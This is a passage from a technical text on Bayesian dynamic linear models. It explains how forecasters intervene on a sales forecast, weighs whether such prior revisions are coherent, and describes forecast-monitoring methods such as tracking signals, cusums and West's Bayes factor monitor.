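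The table compares these interventions with leaving the model alone, with an override, and with a shock of 25 units that the manager treats as certain. The last two columns give the model's level after one week, first if the news was right and sales are 130, then if it was wrong and sales are 100.

| Treatment | Published forecast | Variance of the model's forecast | Level after sales of 130 | Level after sales of 100 |
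|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 25 | 106 | 100 |
| Override to 125 | 125 | 25 | 106 | 100 |
| Added uncertainty only ($h=0$, $H=100$) | 100 | 125 | 125.2 | 100 |
| Shock with uncertainty ($h=25$, $H=100$) | 125 | 125 | 129.2 | 104 |
| Shock treated as certain ($h=25$, $H=0$) | 125 | 25 | 126 | 120 |

How quickly the model recovers from a mistaken intervention depends much on the variance $H$. If the competitor stays after all, the manager who allowed for uncertainty has a surplus of 25 units in the first week and a forecast only 4 units too high for the second. The forecast of the manager who was certain is still 20 units too high after a week, and that error then shrinks by only a fifth each week. A forecaster who is unsure how large to make $H$ should therefore usually err on the high side. The drawback is that the model temporarily overreacts to noise: a random excess of 5 units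 would move the level by 4.2 units instead of 1.

A forecaster can also add uncertainty by lowering the discount factor for one week. Yanchenko and colleagues note that discount factors that change over time have always been part of Bayesian intervention. To raise the company's variance from 4 to 105 this way, the manager would have to cut the factor from 0.8 to about 0.04. The model would then treat almost nothing from the past as still relevant. Most managers would probably find it easier to state a likely range for the change in sales.

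### Why an override fades from the model

After an override to 125 and sales of 130, the model's own level is only 106. A manager who keeps adding 25 to the model's forecast would publish 131 in the second week, which is almost exactly right. But the model's level keeps rising toward 130 as new sales come in, so the next published forecasts are 135.8 and 139.6, and they approach 155 while actual sales stay at 130. They are too high because the adjustment adds the effect of the competitor's departure again when the sales figures already reflect it.

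The manager acts only once with the shock. If sales stay at 130, the estimated level is 0.8 units too low after the first week and about 0.4 after the second.

The override has one advantage in the table, because it leaves the model's level at exactly 100 if the news is false. A manager loses little by overriding the forecast for a single exceptional week, such as when a shop closes for a funeral, and then discarding that week's sales figure.

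### Choosing when the shock takes effect

A forecaster can schedule a shock for a future week. If the competitor is due to leave in four weeks, the forecasts for the next three weeks keep their mean of 100 and their variances of 25, 26 and 27. From the fourth week the mean is 125, and that week's variance is 28 + 100 = 128. A buyer who orders a month ahead can use the revised forecast in today's order.

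Yanchenko and colleagues mention holidays as a case that calls for this kind of outside information. Their retail model forecasts 12 weeks ahead, so a holiday affects forecasts made up to 12 weeks before it. Someone has to supply the holiday pattern if the data record is too short for the model to estimate it as a seasonal component.

If the manager hears about the competitor only after the first week at 130, the model has already moved to 106, with a variance of 4. Setting $h = 0$ and $H = 100$ at this point adds uncertainty but no direction, so the second week's forecast stays at 106 and the company is short by 24 units. The second week's sales then raise the level to 106 + 0.84 × 24, or 126.2. The shortfalls over the three weeks are 30, 24 and 3.8 units, compared with 30, 24 and 19.2 without intervention.

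The manager could do better by rerunning the first week's update with the news included, since the DLM needs only the previous week's mean and variance to redo it. This gives a level of 129.2 in time for the second forecast. The rerun is sound only if the manager based the rise of 25 on knowledge of the competitor, because if the rise was inferred from the sales of 130, the update would use that figure twice.

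Often nobody knows the cause of a surprising observation. Oakley lists three possibilities: it may be a one-off outlier, the level may have shifted, or the growth rate may have changed. Oakley suggests discarding the observation and increasing the uncertainty about the state, so that the next few observations can show which explanation is right. For the company, this means keeping the level at 100 after the week of 130 and adding 100 to its variance for the following week. If sales are 130 again, the level moves to 125.2, and if they return to 100, it stays at 100.

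If the change is real, a manager who adds the same uncertainty but uses the observation raises the estimated level to 125.2 a week earlier than one who ignores it. If the 130 was a fluke, however, that manager's next forecast is 25 units too high, and the estimated level is still 113 after a normal week. The better choice depends on how common flukes are in the series and whether the company loses more from unsold stock or missed sales.

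### Changing only some components

When the state has several components, the forecaster can apply the intervention only to those the news concerns. The shock's mean $h_t$ is then a vector and $H_t$ is a matrix, and components whose entries in both are zero receive no extra change.

Take a model with a level of 100 and a growth rate of zero, and suppose the prior variance matrix is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 1\\ 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

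With an observation variance of 20, the weights are 0.2 for the level and 0.04 for growth. Sales of 130 therefore raise the level by 6 units and growth by 1.2 units a week. Part of a single jump thus enters the model as a new upward trend, which alone adds 12 units to the forecast ten weeks ahead.

The manager knows that a competitor's departure should raise sales once, so the extra uncertainty belongs to the level:

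$$H = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights become 0.84 and 0.008. With $h = 0$, sales of 130 now raise the level by 25.2 units and growth by only 0.24. Growth still changes because the off-diagonal entries of $R$ link it to the level, a side effect that Oakley also points out.

If the news were instead about growth, such as a city's approval of new housing near the store, the manager would put the extra variance in the lower right corner. In this model, the current week's growth affects the level only from the following week, so the intervention doesn't change the first forecast.

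Oakley advises increasing uncertainty only for components that might really change, unless the source of the change is completely unknown. Oakley also advises caution, because a forecaster can seldom be sure that a component will not change. These two pieces of advice can conflict, and the choice between them should depend on what the forecaster knows about the cause. The sales manager has a specific reason to expect a jump in the level. When a spike is unexplained, not increasing the uncertainty about the growth rate could leave the model unable to follow a real trend. Oakley notes that forecasters commonly set $H_t$ to a multiple of the latest posterior variance matrix, $C_{t-1}$, which increases all the variances in proportion.

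### A patient after heart surgery

Oakley applied this to the heart surgery patients. A clinician who sees a low and falling urine output may give a "fluid challenge", a dose of fluid that should raise the output if the patient's kidneys are not severely failing. A fluid challenge that includes the drug furosemide should work within 15 minutes, in time for the next hourly reading. When the clinician intervenes this way, the forecaster responds by changing the model.

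The model tracked the level and growth rate of the logarithm of urine output. The hospital's data did not include the strength of the fluids, so Oakley had no basis for choosing the size of their effect. Even the direction was hard to predict, because failing kidneys might not respond. Oakley therefore set $h$ to zero and increased the prior variances of the state.

In one patient's series, the intervention came at hour 70, and the output then changed sharply. The intervention added uncertainty to the model, which then adapted quickly to the new trend. Without it, the model forecast badly and did not recover, and its prediction intervals were of no use to clinicians. Oakley also shows the feedback version, in which the variances increase at hour 71, after the forecasts have deteriorated.

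This demonstration was made after the fact on a series that suits the method, and it does not measure how much the forecasts improved. It does show that knowing only the time of an event can be enough to correct a failing model. A clinician at the bedside who knows the strength of the dose could also supply a mean for the shock.

### Replacing the prior outright

The forecaster can also specify the state's new mean $a_t^*$ and variance $R_t^*$ directly, instead of stating a change. The Kurit series of drug sales starts from such a judgement. The company expected an increase of 30 per cent and set the level's mean to 130 units. It thought the level could lie anywhere within a range of about 80 units. Taking that range as four standard deviations gives a standard deviation of 20 and a variance of 400.

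The increase was larger than expected. The first month's sales were 150 units, which moved the level from 130 to 146. By the ninth month it was 143. If the company had given its guess a variance of 20, which is the model's variance in a settled state, the first month would have moved the level only to 134. As with the competitor, the large variance reduced the effect of a wrong guess.

Replacing the prior can also reduce uncertainty, which adding a shock can never do, because a variance $H$ cannot be negative. Suppose the company signs a contract for almost its entire output, and the manager now puts the level at 130 with a variance of 1. The old variance was 5. To get from the old prior to the new one, the forecaster can stretch or shrink the old state and then move it:

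$$\theta_t^* = K_t\theta_t + h_t, \qquad h_t = a_t^* - K_ta_t$$

where the matrix $K_t$ satisfies $K_tR_tK_t' = R_t^*$. For a single level, $K$ is the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old, $\sqrt{1/5}$ or 0.447, and $h$ is 130 − 44.7 = 85.3. The new level has mean 44.7 + 85.3 = 130 and variance 0.2 × 5 = 1, as the manager wanted.

The next forecast has mean 130 and variance 21, and the updating weight falls to 0.05, so the model will barely respond to the first sales figure. If the customer cancels the contract, the company will need to intervene again quickly. A forecaster should therefore have firm evidence, such as a signed contract, before reducing the variance.

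The formula links the new level to the old one, so if the old level was higher than the company thought, the new one will be too. The manager might instead draw the new level from a normal distribution with mean 130 and variance 1, which would give the same forecasts but remove the link. This is better if the contract replaces all the old business, because past demand then has no bearing on future sales.

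### Adding a new effect

A shock merges with the level and cannot be separated from it later. When the effect may end or recur, the forecaster can give it a place of its own in the state:

$$Y_t = \mu_t + x_t\gamma + \nu_t, \qquad \gamma \sim N(25, 100)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 in weeks when the effect operates and 0 otherwise. This is Box and Tiao's indicator variable with a prior added, so the company can forecast the effect before observing it.

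Suppose the competitor is closing for refurbishment and will reopen in the spring. The first forecast has mean 100 + 25 = 125 and variance 5 + 100 + 20 = 125, just as with the shock. The updating weights are 5/125 for the level and 100/125 for the effect. After sales of 130, the level is 100.2 and the effect is 29, which add up to 129.2, as before.

When the competitor reopens, the manager sets $x_t$ to 0, and the forecast returns at once to the underlying level, near 100. A manager who had instead added a shock to the level would have to estimate a second shock to undo the first. The company can also keep the effect estimated from this closure and start from it, rather than from a guess, if the competitor closes again next year.

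At first, the effect is only partly separated from the level. After one week, the variance of the effect has fallen from 100 to 20, but its covariance with the level is −4. A higher effect would mean a lower level, because the sales figure reflects only their sum. Sales in the weeks after the competitor reopens will help to separate them.

*State space models for non-stationary intermittently coupled systems* (2017) uses an added effect to model the North Atlantic Oscillation, an air-pressure pattern that affects European winters. In the model, an unseen process acts on the series from time to time. In one version the process shifts the mean of the series, and in another it changes the autocorrelation, the degree to which each value resembles earlier ones. Only the version with a shifting mean reproduced both the observed variation between years and the observed autocorrelation. In a check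 with different priors, the Bayes factor in favour of the shifting mean was 37,421.

Those priors were extremely wide. For the logarithm of the effect's variance, the central 95 per cent ran from −16 to +16, so the estimates depended almost entirely on the data. Such wide priors suit the study of a long record, but the sales manager needs a prior like $N(25, 100)$ because the company has to order stock before any data on the effect exist.

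### Why the altered model is still a DLM

Oakley quotes a theorem from West and Harrison's book that covers the shock. Given the intervention information and the past data, the model is still a DLM, with the evolution equation

$$\theta_t = G_t\theta_{t-1} + \omega_t^*, \qquad \omega_t^* \sim N(h_t,\, W_t + H_t)$$

The model keeps its standard form because the sum of two independent normal steps is another normal step. The only difference is that the mean of this step need not be zero. The other interventions also keep the standard form. Discarding an observation changes $V_t$. Replacing the prior by the stretch-and-move formula changes $G_t$ to $K_tG_t$ and gives the evolution step a mean of $h_t$ and a variance of $K_tW_tK_t'$. Adding an effect lengthens the state by one element. In each case the usual equations apply, and later weeks need no special treatment.

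The intervention therefore wears off without anyone having to switch the model back to its steady setting. The company's updating weight is 0.84 in the first week after the shock. With an evolution variance of 1, it then falls to 0.47, 0.34 and 0.28, on its way back to 0.20. No fixed discount factor could make the model adapt quickly in the week of the jump and become steady again afterwards. If the model continues to discount by 0.8, the weight falls more slowly, to 0.51, 0.39 and 0.33, because the evolution variance is then a share of a larger total.

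The standard form also matters for looking back. A company may want to know what the level was in past weeks, using everything it has learned since. Statisticians call this smoothing. For one step back, the revised mean of the earlier state is

$$m_{t-1}^s = m_{t-1} + B_{t-1}(m_t^s - a_t^*), \qquad B_{t-1} = C_{t-1}G_t'(R_t^*)^{-1}$$

where the superscript $s$ marks estimates that use later data. The factor $B_{t-1}$ determines how far a surprise in one week changes the estimate for the week before. Without an intervention it is 4/5, or 0.8. With the shock it is 4/105, or 0.04.

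Suppose sales were steady at 100 for a long time before the competitor left and have been steady at 130 since. Without an intervention, the model's retrospective estimates of the level are 113 for the last week before the departure and 117 for the first week after it, so the sudden jump looks like a gradual climb that began weeks too early. With the shock placed at the time of the departure, the estimates are 100.2 and 129.8.

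An analyst who used the first set of estimates to judge a promotion run in the weeks before the competitor left would compare sales with too high a level and probably conclude that the promotion had failed. The company can avoid this error only if it has kept the date, mean and variance of the shock. West and Harrison's notation allows for this record by including $I_t$ in the information set $D_t$ with the week's sales figure.

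## Whether such changes are consistent with Bayesian reasoning

Bayesians are supposed to change their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. A sales manager who moves the level from 100 to 125 on hearing that a competitor will leave has not applied the theorem to anything, but has simply written down a new prior. The argument that this is still sound Bayesian practice has four steps:

1. The model's distribution for the level, $p(\theta_t \mid D_{t-1})$, is conditional on past sales and whatever else has already gone into the model.
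2. The news about the competitor is further information about the level.
3. A rational forecaster conditions on all the available information.
4. The forecaster should therefore use $p(\theta_t \mid D_{t-1}, I_t)$, which reflects the news.

The premises are hard to dispute for ordinary news. They are easier to dispute for a sales target, since *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) argues that conditioning is generally not justified for a constraint that someone imposes. The difficulty is getting from the fourth step to an actual distribution.

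### The missing probability

Bayes' theorem would give the new prior as

$$p(\theta_t \mid D_{t-1}, I_t) \propto p(I_t \mid \theta_t, D_{t-1})\; p(\theta_t \mid D_{t-1})$$

The first factor on the right is the probability of hearing this news at each possible level of sales. The company's DLM has two equations about sales and none about competitors, so it does not supply that factor.

The manager also cannot explain the new prior afterwards as the old one conditioned on the news of the competitor's departure. Under the old prior, with mean 100 and variance 5, the probability of a level above 125 is about 2.5 in $10^{29}$. Under the new prior, with mean 125 and variance 105, it is one half. Conditioning on news can raise a probability from $p$ to one half only if the news had a probability of at most $2p$. The competitor's departure would therefore have had a probability of at most 5 in $10^{29}$,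 and nobody at the company believed it was that unlikely.

It makes more sense to read the routine model as a forecast for weeks without special news. Say the manager thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of hearing such news in a given week. The full prior is then a mixture:

$$0.99\,N(100,\,5) + 0.01\,N(125,\,105)$$

The second part of the mixture applies if the news comes, and the first part applies if it doesn't. In this larger model, the intervention is ordinary conditioning on whether the news comes. The mixture has a mean of 100.25 and a variance of 12.2, so a forecast made before the manager knows whether there will be news should be less certain than the routine one.

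But a company can't build the larger model in full, because that would require a probability for every piece of news that might arrive. The manager therefore has to assess the new prior directly. Bayes' theorem applies again from the next sales figure onwards.

### The case for conditioning only

Some Bayesians hold that beliefs should change only by conditioning. Their main argument is the diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets over time that a person accepts as fair but is certain to lose. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) presents the philosophers Paul Teller and David Lewis's version.

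Imagine a ticket that pays £100 if sales exceed 120 units in the last week of the month. The manager thinks this has a probability of one half and would buy or sell the ticket for £50. The manager also has a rule for next week: the price will be £60 if sales are high and £20 if they are low, which the manager considers equally likely. The expected future price is therefore £40. A bookmaker can now make three trades, all at prices the manager considers fair:

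1. Sell the manager the ticket for £50.
2. Pay the manager £40 for a promise to hand over, next week, whatever the ticket's price then is.
3. Collect that sum next week and use it to buy the ticket back.

The bookmaker gains £10 whatever happens. Conditional probabilities can't lead to this loss, because their average is always the present probability. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* also derives the largest share of wealth that the manager can lose through such trades. It is $D/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the greatest gap between the present probabilities and the average of the future ones. Here $D$ is 0.1, so the share is about 9 per cent.

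The statistician Stephen Senn takes the strict view of what Bayesian theory requires, though he does not recommend working that way. Mayo, in *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?*, quotes his test of whether an approach is Bayesian, which is that "no conceivable possible constellation of results" could make its user wish to change the prior. In Senn's view, anyone who does wish to change it started with the wrong prior, which would have been wrong even if the data had raised no doubts. In the discussion after Mayo's essay, Senn compares a prior to data already collected and asks what statistical procedure would allow people to change their data.

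### What the bets leave open

The Dutch book argument applies to a manager who has announced a rule for revising beliefs. In *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, Goldstein notes that it excludes only non-Bayesian rules that depend solely on present beliefs and the observed values. By the time the sales figures arrive, the manager may also have heard something unexpected or thought harder about the problem. Goldstein could not remember a non-trivial Bayesian analysis that had followed the official procedure.

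Goldstein thinks it is contradictory to defend the procedure by reading a conditional probability as the belief to hold after learning the sales figure "and nothing else", because having learned nothing else is also information, and the original condition did not include it. In the mixture above, for example, the manager can infer from a quiet week that the competitor is probably staying, which lowers the expected level from 100.25 to 100.

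Vovk (2023), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, traces the strict rule to the principle of total evidence, which requires that the new observation be the only thing the forecaster has learned. That may be reasonable for coin tosses, but a weather forecaster learns much more between Monday and Tuesday than that Monday was dry, including reports from weather stations around the world. Conditioning on the rainfall record alone would ignore that evidence. The sales manager also learns more than the sales figures, so the principle behind strict conditioning counts against conditioning on those figures alone.

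### How beliefs at different times relate

In *Does Bayes Theorem Work?*, Goldstein argues that conditioning does not dictate later beliefs. A conditional probability is the price someone would pay today for a bet that is called off, with the money refunded, if the condition fails. It is a present judgement about a bet, and a later judgement can differ from it. Goldstein calls equating the two an example of the "modeller's fallacy", the mistake of treating an analysis of a model as an analysis of the real thing.

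He replaces the strict rule with a weaker one, the temporal sure preference principle. If you are certain that at some future time you will prefer one small penalty to another, you should not prefer the other now. The principle constrains your present preferences but not your future ones, because you will know more later.

From this Goldstein derives a relation between the two kinds of judgement. For the company's level it is

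$$E_t(\mu) = E(\mu \mid Y) + R, \qquad E(R \mid Y) = 0$$

Here $E_t(\mu)$ is the manager's estimate after the week, $E(\mu \mid Y)$ is the model's estimate from the sales figure $Y$, and $R$ is everything else that changes the manager's mind. The model's estimate is thus a forecast of the manager's later judgement, with an error that averages zero. The derivation penalises each estimate by its squared error. The manager is sure to prefer the later estimate to any other figure available by then, so must already expect it to have the smallest squared error.

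Before the week begins, the routine model gives the level a variance of 5. The sales figure will resolve 1 unit of this. The other 4 are divided between $R$, the part that other information will resolve, and the part that will remain unknown. $R$ should be large for a company with a well-informed sales force and close to zero for one whose managers know only the sales figures.

The condition that $R$ averages zero restricts interventions, since a manager may revise upward on news but may not expect to revise upward on balance. The bookmaker's trades succeed against a manager who expects this, even without an announced rule, because they require only that the manager's expected future price differ from the present one.

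### Whether anything is then permitted

One objection is that a forecaster who is free to write down a new prior can justify any forecast. Vovk proves a result that seems to confirm this. For any sequence of outcomes and any sequence of forecasts that give every possible outcome some probability, there is a larger model in which each forecast follows from the one before by conditioning on hidden information. Coherence alone therefore does not restrict how forecasts change from one to the next, and a manager who moves the level to 125 one week and 60 the next could claim to have had news both times.

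Coherence does not guarantee that a forecaster's first prior is sensible, and Goldstein sees no more reason to expect a rule for changing beliefs than a rule for forming them. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to forbid intervention, but it also means that forecasters cannot justify a particular intervention by calling it coherent. They have to justify it by the quality of their information and their track record.

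Vovk proposes to test that record by betting. A bettor called Sceptic starts with £1 and may never go into debt. At each step Sceptic buys or sells tickets on future outcomes at the forecaster's current prices, then closes the position at the next prices. If the forecasts are sound, the chance that Sceptic ever multiplies the money tenfold is at most one in ten.

Suppose a manager overreacts to news, so that the price of a ticket that pays £1 if sales are high repeatedly rises to 60p and then falls back to 55p. Sceptic, starting with £1, can sell two and a half tickets at 60p, since the most they could lose is that £1, and buy them back at 55p for a gain of 12.5p. By staking all their money each time, Sceptic has about £10.50 after 20 rounds. Vovk also shows how to separate the winnings from bets on the next observation from the winnings from bets on the gap between the new forecast and the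 one that conditioning would have given. A company that keeps both forecasts can therefore test its interventions separately from its model, though it needs many interventions before the result means much.

### Good and Lindley on revising a prior

The manager in these examples learned something from outside the sales figures. Revising a prior because of the data themselves is more controversial. Mayo collects remarks on this by several statisticians, including two prominent Bayesians, I. J. Good and Dennis Lindley, from 1971.

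Good advised people to imagine all possible results in advance and choose a prior they would accept whichever occurred. The company's manager would ask what to believe after sales of 70, 100 or 130, and would widen the prior if any answer seemed absurd. Since nobody can do this exhaustively, Good allowed people to change a prior after seeing the results. He said this required "rationality of type II", his term for rationality that takes into account the time and effort of thinking. When revising the prior, the forecaster does thinking that they could have done earlier but reasonably did not.

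Lindley went further: "if a prior leads to an unacceptable posterior then I modify it". Mayo worries that this invites people to confirm what they already believe. A manager who finds a forecast of 106 unacceptable may know something about demand, or may want a higher number after promising the directors 120. In the discussion of Mayo's essay, the Bayesian statistician Andrew Gelman offers a more defensible version of Lindley's position. He argues that if a model's results make no sense to you, you have information that is missing from the model, and you should improve the model. He would apply this to any part of a model, not only the prior. By this argument, the manager should be able to say what information is missing.

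### A tip that customers have already acted on

A planner now tells the manager that the competitor has gone and that sales should rise by 25 units. But the customers switched three weeks ago, and the company has sold 130 units a week since then. The model's level has already risen part of the way, to 114.6. If the manager adds the 25 units now, the next forecast is 139.6, which counts the same customers twice, once through the sales figures and again through the tip. If the manager instead enters the tip as a shock in the week the customers switched, with the usual variance of 100, and reruns the three updates, the forecast is 129.7.

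The objection that intervention counts evidence twice is therefore correct about the first forecast but not about the second. The factor $p(I_t \mid \theta_t, D_{t-1})$ is conditional on the sales history as well as the level. If the planner inferred the competitor's departure only from a chart of those sales, the tip is equally probable at every level once the history is known, so it should not change the prior. The planner may still be right to criticise the model for adapting too slowly, but that criticism is not additional evidence about the level.

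Strict conditioning has an advantage here. A company that modelled tips and sales together would have a probability for each tip given each sales history, and Bayes' theorem would avoid the double count automatically. But few companies have recorded enough tips to estimate such a model. With direct assessment, the manager has to ask where the planner's information came from and when the change began, which is easy to forget. Mayo cites James Berger's observation that statisticians typically ask experts for a prior after the experts have seen the data.

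### An outlier removed because it spoiled the fit

In another week the company sells 130 units after a long run near 100. The manager has no outside information but discards the figure because it is so far from the forecast. Bayes' theorem gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, so using hindsight is not necessarily a mistake. If an invoice found the following week shows that a wholesaler bought 30 units for a single event, the company may use it. Without an invoice, the manager has no evidence except the size of the figure.

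The size of a sales figure alone can't show whether it reflects a fluke or a lasting shift in the level. Suppose the manager had said in advance that 1 per cent of weeks contain a fluke and 1 per cent a lasting shift, either of which adds 475 to the forecast variance. After sales of 130, the probability that the week was ordinary is below 1 in 100,000. A fluke and a shift remain equally probable, because the forecast density at 130 is the same for both. The estimated level should be 100.3 if the figure was a fluke and 128.8 if it was a shift. Discarding the figure assumes that it was certainly a fluke, when the probability of that is only about one half.

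Habitual removal also makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are. If the company drops every week more than two standard deviations from the forecast and estimates its variance from the rest, a true standard deviation of 5 will appear to be about 4.4. Nearly 8 per cent of ordinary weeks will then fall outside limits that should exclude fewer than 5 per cent.

Even an honest search for causes can introduce bias if it begins only after a bad forecast. If a wholesaler orders 30 units in a week when other customers buy 75, nobody would investigate the total of 105. The company would therefore correct for such orders only when its other sales were good. David Cox, another statistician Mayo quotes, saw nothing inherently inconsistent in revising a prior after seeing the data, but warned that people can make even very surprising effects seem plausible afterwards.

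Senn identifies a subtler problem, which arises even in years when the manager makes no exceptions. Suppose the manager would have discarded any figure that looked wrong, but this year none did. The published uncertainty is then too small, because it is the same as if the manager had been committed to the model throughout.

### Safeguards

A strict Bayesian would want the exceptions built into the model beforehand, with probabilities for flukes, shifts and the more common kinds of news. Where that is too much work, the manager can use Good's imagined results instead, deciding in advance what to do about sales of 130. The manager can also define exclusions by cause, such as any single order above 20 units, so that they apply in both good and bad weeks. Senn would also want analysts to report how they searched for a model and allow for the search in their stated uncertainty.

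Goldstein's standard requires a named, knowledgeable person whose reasoning is documented well enough for other experts to criticise. His condition on $R$ adds a numerical check that the gaps between the manager's estimates and the model's average about zero. If 18 of the last 20 interventions were upward, either the manager is too optimistic or the model is missing a source of growth. Vovk's test also requires the company to keep the forecast the model would have made without the intervention.

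All of these checks depend on a record made before the outcome is known. For the planner's tip, the record would give the date, the source, the expected change and its variance, the week in which the change should begin, and the latest sales figure the planner had seen. When an intervention follows a bad forecast, the manager can't make the record before that week's sales are known, but can still complete it before the next figure arrives.

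## How a model's forecasts are monitored

A company must notice a bad forecast before it can correct the model. Nobody can judge thousands of errors a week by eye, so management by exception depends on a monitor. This is a routine that compares each outcome with its forecast and signals when the model is doing badly.

In the sales example, the forecast has mean 100 and standard deviation 5. Sales of 108 are probably a chance miss, since errors at least that large occur in about one ordinary week in nine. Sales of 130 are too high to be a chance miss. They could be an outlier, such as a wholesaler's single order, or the first week of an abrupt change. In a slow drift, each week may look normal on its own. If demand grows by 1.4 units a week and the model has no growth term, its forecasts fall behind until they are 7 units too low. The model then corrects its forecast by 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 units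 a week, which matches the growth, so the gap stays at 7 while the growth lasts.

A single observation is not enough to tell an outlier from an abrupt change, so a good monitor signals promptly in either case. It also does not signal for most chance errors, and it adds up small errors that point to a drift.

### Tracking signals and cumulative sums

The oldest monitors add up forecast errors. A tracking signal divides the running total of the errors by the mean absolute error. When forecasts are unbiased, positive and negative errors tend to cancel. During the drift, with errors of 7 and a usual mean absolute error of about 4, the signal would rise by about 1.75 a week.

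In 1964 Trigg proposed a version that smooths both quantities, so that old errors fade:

$$E_t = \beta e_t + (1-\beta)E_{t-1}, \qquad M_t = \beta |e_t| + (1-\beta)M_{t-1}, \qquad T_t = E_t/M_t$$

The signal $T_t$ always lies between −1 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a value above 0.51 suggests that the errors are not random. The signal can miss a huge error at first because the error raises both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. If sales jump to 130 when $E$ is 0 and $M$ is 4, the signal is 3/6.6, or 0.45, so an error of six standard deviations produces no warning until the signal passes 0.51 a week later.

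A cumulative sum, or cusum, restarts whenever it falls below zero. For standardised errors, which are errors divided by the forecast's standard deviation, a cusum for high sales is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - c)$$

and it gives a warning when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $d$. The allowance $c$ pulls the sum down in ordinary weeks. The restart prevents a long run of low sales from cancelling the high sales that follow.

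An early paper in *Operations Research*, *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques for the Control of Routine Forecasts*, applied cusums to sales. It uses them to detect a change in the pattern of demand when demand is fairly steady and, when changes are more frequent, to detect that the forecasting system is no longer adequate. It also studies how to tell a change in trend from a change in level. Someone has to choose the constants in all these methods, whereas in the Bayesian method they follow from a description of the failure the company fears and the strength of evidence it requires.

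### A Bayes factor for each forecast

West published the Bayesian method in 1986. It calculates a Bayes factor for the latest observation, comparing the routine model with an alternative forecast:

$$H_t = \frac{p_0(Y_t \mid D_{t-1})}{p_1(Y_t \mid D_{t-1})}$$

Here $p_0$ is the routine model's forecast density and $p_1$ is the alternative's, so a value below 1 favours the alternative.

The formula uses only the alternative's density at the observed value, so the forecaster can create the alternative by shifting or widening the routine forecast, without writing equations for a second model, choosing its priors or updating its state each week. *Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data* (Chen, Irie, West and colleagues, 2016) calls such an alternative "purely synthetic".

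The factors for successive weeks still multiply together, as they do between two complete models, but they imply a strange rival. With a shift of 10 units, sales under the rival average 10 units above the routine forecast, however much the routine model adjusts to the data.

Let $e_t$ now be the standardised error, which has a standard normal distribution if the routine model is sound. To detect a shifted mean, take an alternative in which the error has mean $h$ and the same variance. The constants in the two normal densities cancel, which leaves

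$$H_t = \frac{\exp(-e_t^2/2)}{\exp(-(e_t-h)^2/2)} = \exp\left(\frac{h^2}{2} - h e_t\right)$$

To detect an inflated spread, take an alternative with mean 0 and standard deviation $k$, where $k$ is greater than 1. Its density has an extra factor of $1/k$ in front, so

$$H_t = \frac{\exp(-e_t^2/2)}{k^{-1}\exp(-e_t^2/2k^2)} = k\,\exp\left(-\frac{e_t^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k^2}\right)\right)$$

The table gives both factors for single sales figures when the forecast is 100.

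| Sales | Standardised error | Factor against a mean shift of 2 | Factor against a fourfold spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −3 | 2,981 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| 105 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 107 | 1.4 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 115 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

A monitor based on a mean shift detects changes in one direction only. Sales of 85 are far below the routine forecast, but they favour the routine model by nearly 3,000 to 1 because the alternative forecast of 110 is even further off. A company that fears changes in both directions therefore needs a second monitor with $h = -2$.

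Oakley gives a warning when the factor falls below $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. For a mean shift of $h$ standard deviations, the factor reaches this threshold when the error is $h/2 + 2/h$ standard deviations. The required error is smallest at $h = 2$, where it is 2 standard deviations, so sales above 110 trigger a warning. With a shift of 1 or 4, sales would have to exceed 112.5.

With an inflated spread, an error of 2 does not produce a warning for any value of $k$. The factor is lowest when $k$ equals the size of the error, and even then the error must be about 2.63 to reach the threshold. For larger errors, the choice of $k$ hardly matters. Oakley plots the factor for every whole number $k$ from 2 to 8, and every curve has crossed the threshold by an error of 2.9. When the model must also estimate the observation variance, its forecast distribution has fatter tails, so a large error is less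 surprising. In Oakley's illustration, this raises the error needed from 2.9 to about 3.25.

The same ratio works for any model that produces a forecast density. *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models* (West and Harrison, 1986) extended the method to a wide class of dynamic models, including non-normal and non-linear ones. Chen and colleagues adapted it to count data, using an alternative forecast with the same mean as the routine one but a lower discount factor, and so a larger variance.

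### Why the monitor must forget past successes

Multiplying the factors from every week gives an overall factor for the model, but it can hide a new failure. In an example of Oakley's, each of ten observations has a factor of 2, so the overall factor is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If the eleventh observation is an outlier, its factor must be 1/1,024 to bring the overall factor back to 1. With a fourfold spread in the sales example, that takes an error of 21 units, and bringing the overall factor down to 0.135 takes 23.5 units. Without the ten good weeks, an error of 13.4 units would have been enough for a warning.

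The overall factor's one advantage is that, if the routine model is sound, the factor has at most a 13.5 per cent probability of ever falling to 0.135, however long the company keeps monitoring. The same mathematics limits the winnings of the bettor in Vovk's test. But a company needs to know whether its model is failing now, and to find that out it has to give up the 13.5 per cent limit.

West's solution is to look back only as far as the evidence is worst for the routine model. Let $H_t(j)$ be the product of the latest $j$ factors. The local cumulative factor is the smallest of these products:

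$$L_t = \min_{1 \le j \le t} H_t(j)$$

Every product of two or more factors is this week's factor times a product that ended last week. The smallest is therefore either $H_t$ alone or $H_t$ times last week's minimum:

$$L_t = \min\{H_t,\; H_t L_{t-1}\} = H_t \min\{1,\; L_{t-1}\}$$

If last week's local factor was 1 or more, the past drops out and only the new observation counts. If it was below 1, the evidence against the model carries forward. The run length $l_t$ is the number of observations in the smallest product:

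$$l_t = \begin{cases} 1 + l_{t-1} & \text{if } L_{t-1} < 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } L_{t-1} \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

The monitor stores only these two numbers for each series, and each has its own threshold. Chen and colleagues suggest, for example, a warning when the factor falls to 0.1 or the run length reaches 4.

The threshold crossed helps identify the problem. If $H_t$ is low by itself, the latest figure is either an outlier or the start of an abrupt change. If $H_t$ is acceptable but $L_t$ is low, the model probably began to fail $l_t - 1$ weeks ago. A long run length without a low factor suggests a slow drift.

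Oakley works through eight steps with a threshold of 0.135. The table adds the overall factor for comparison.

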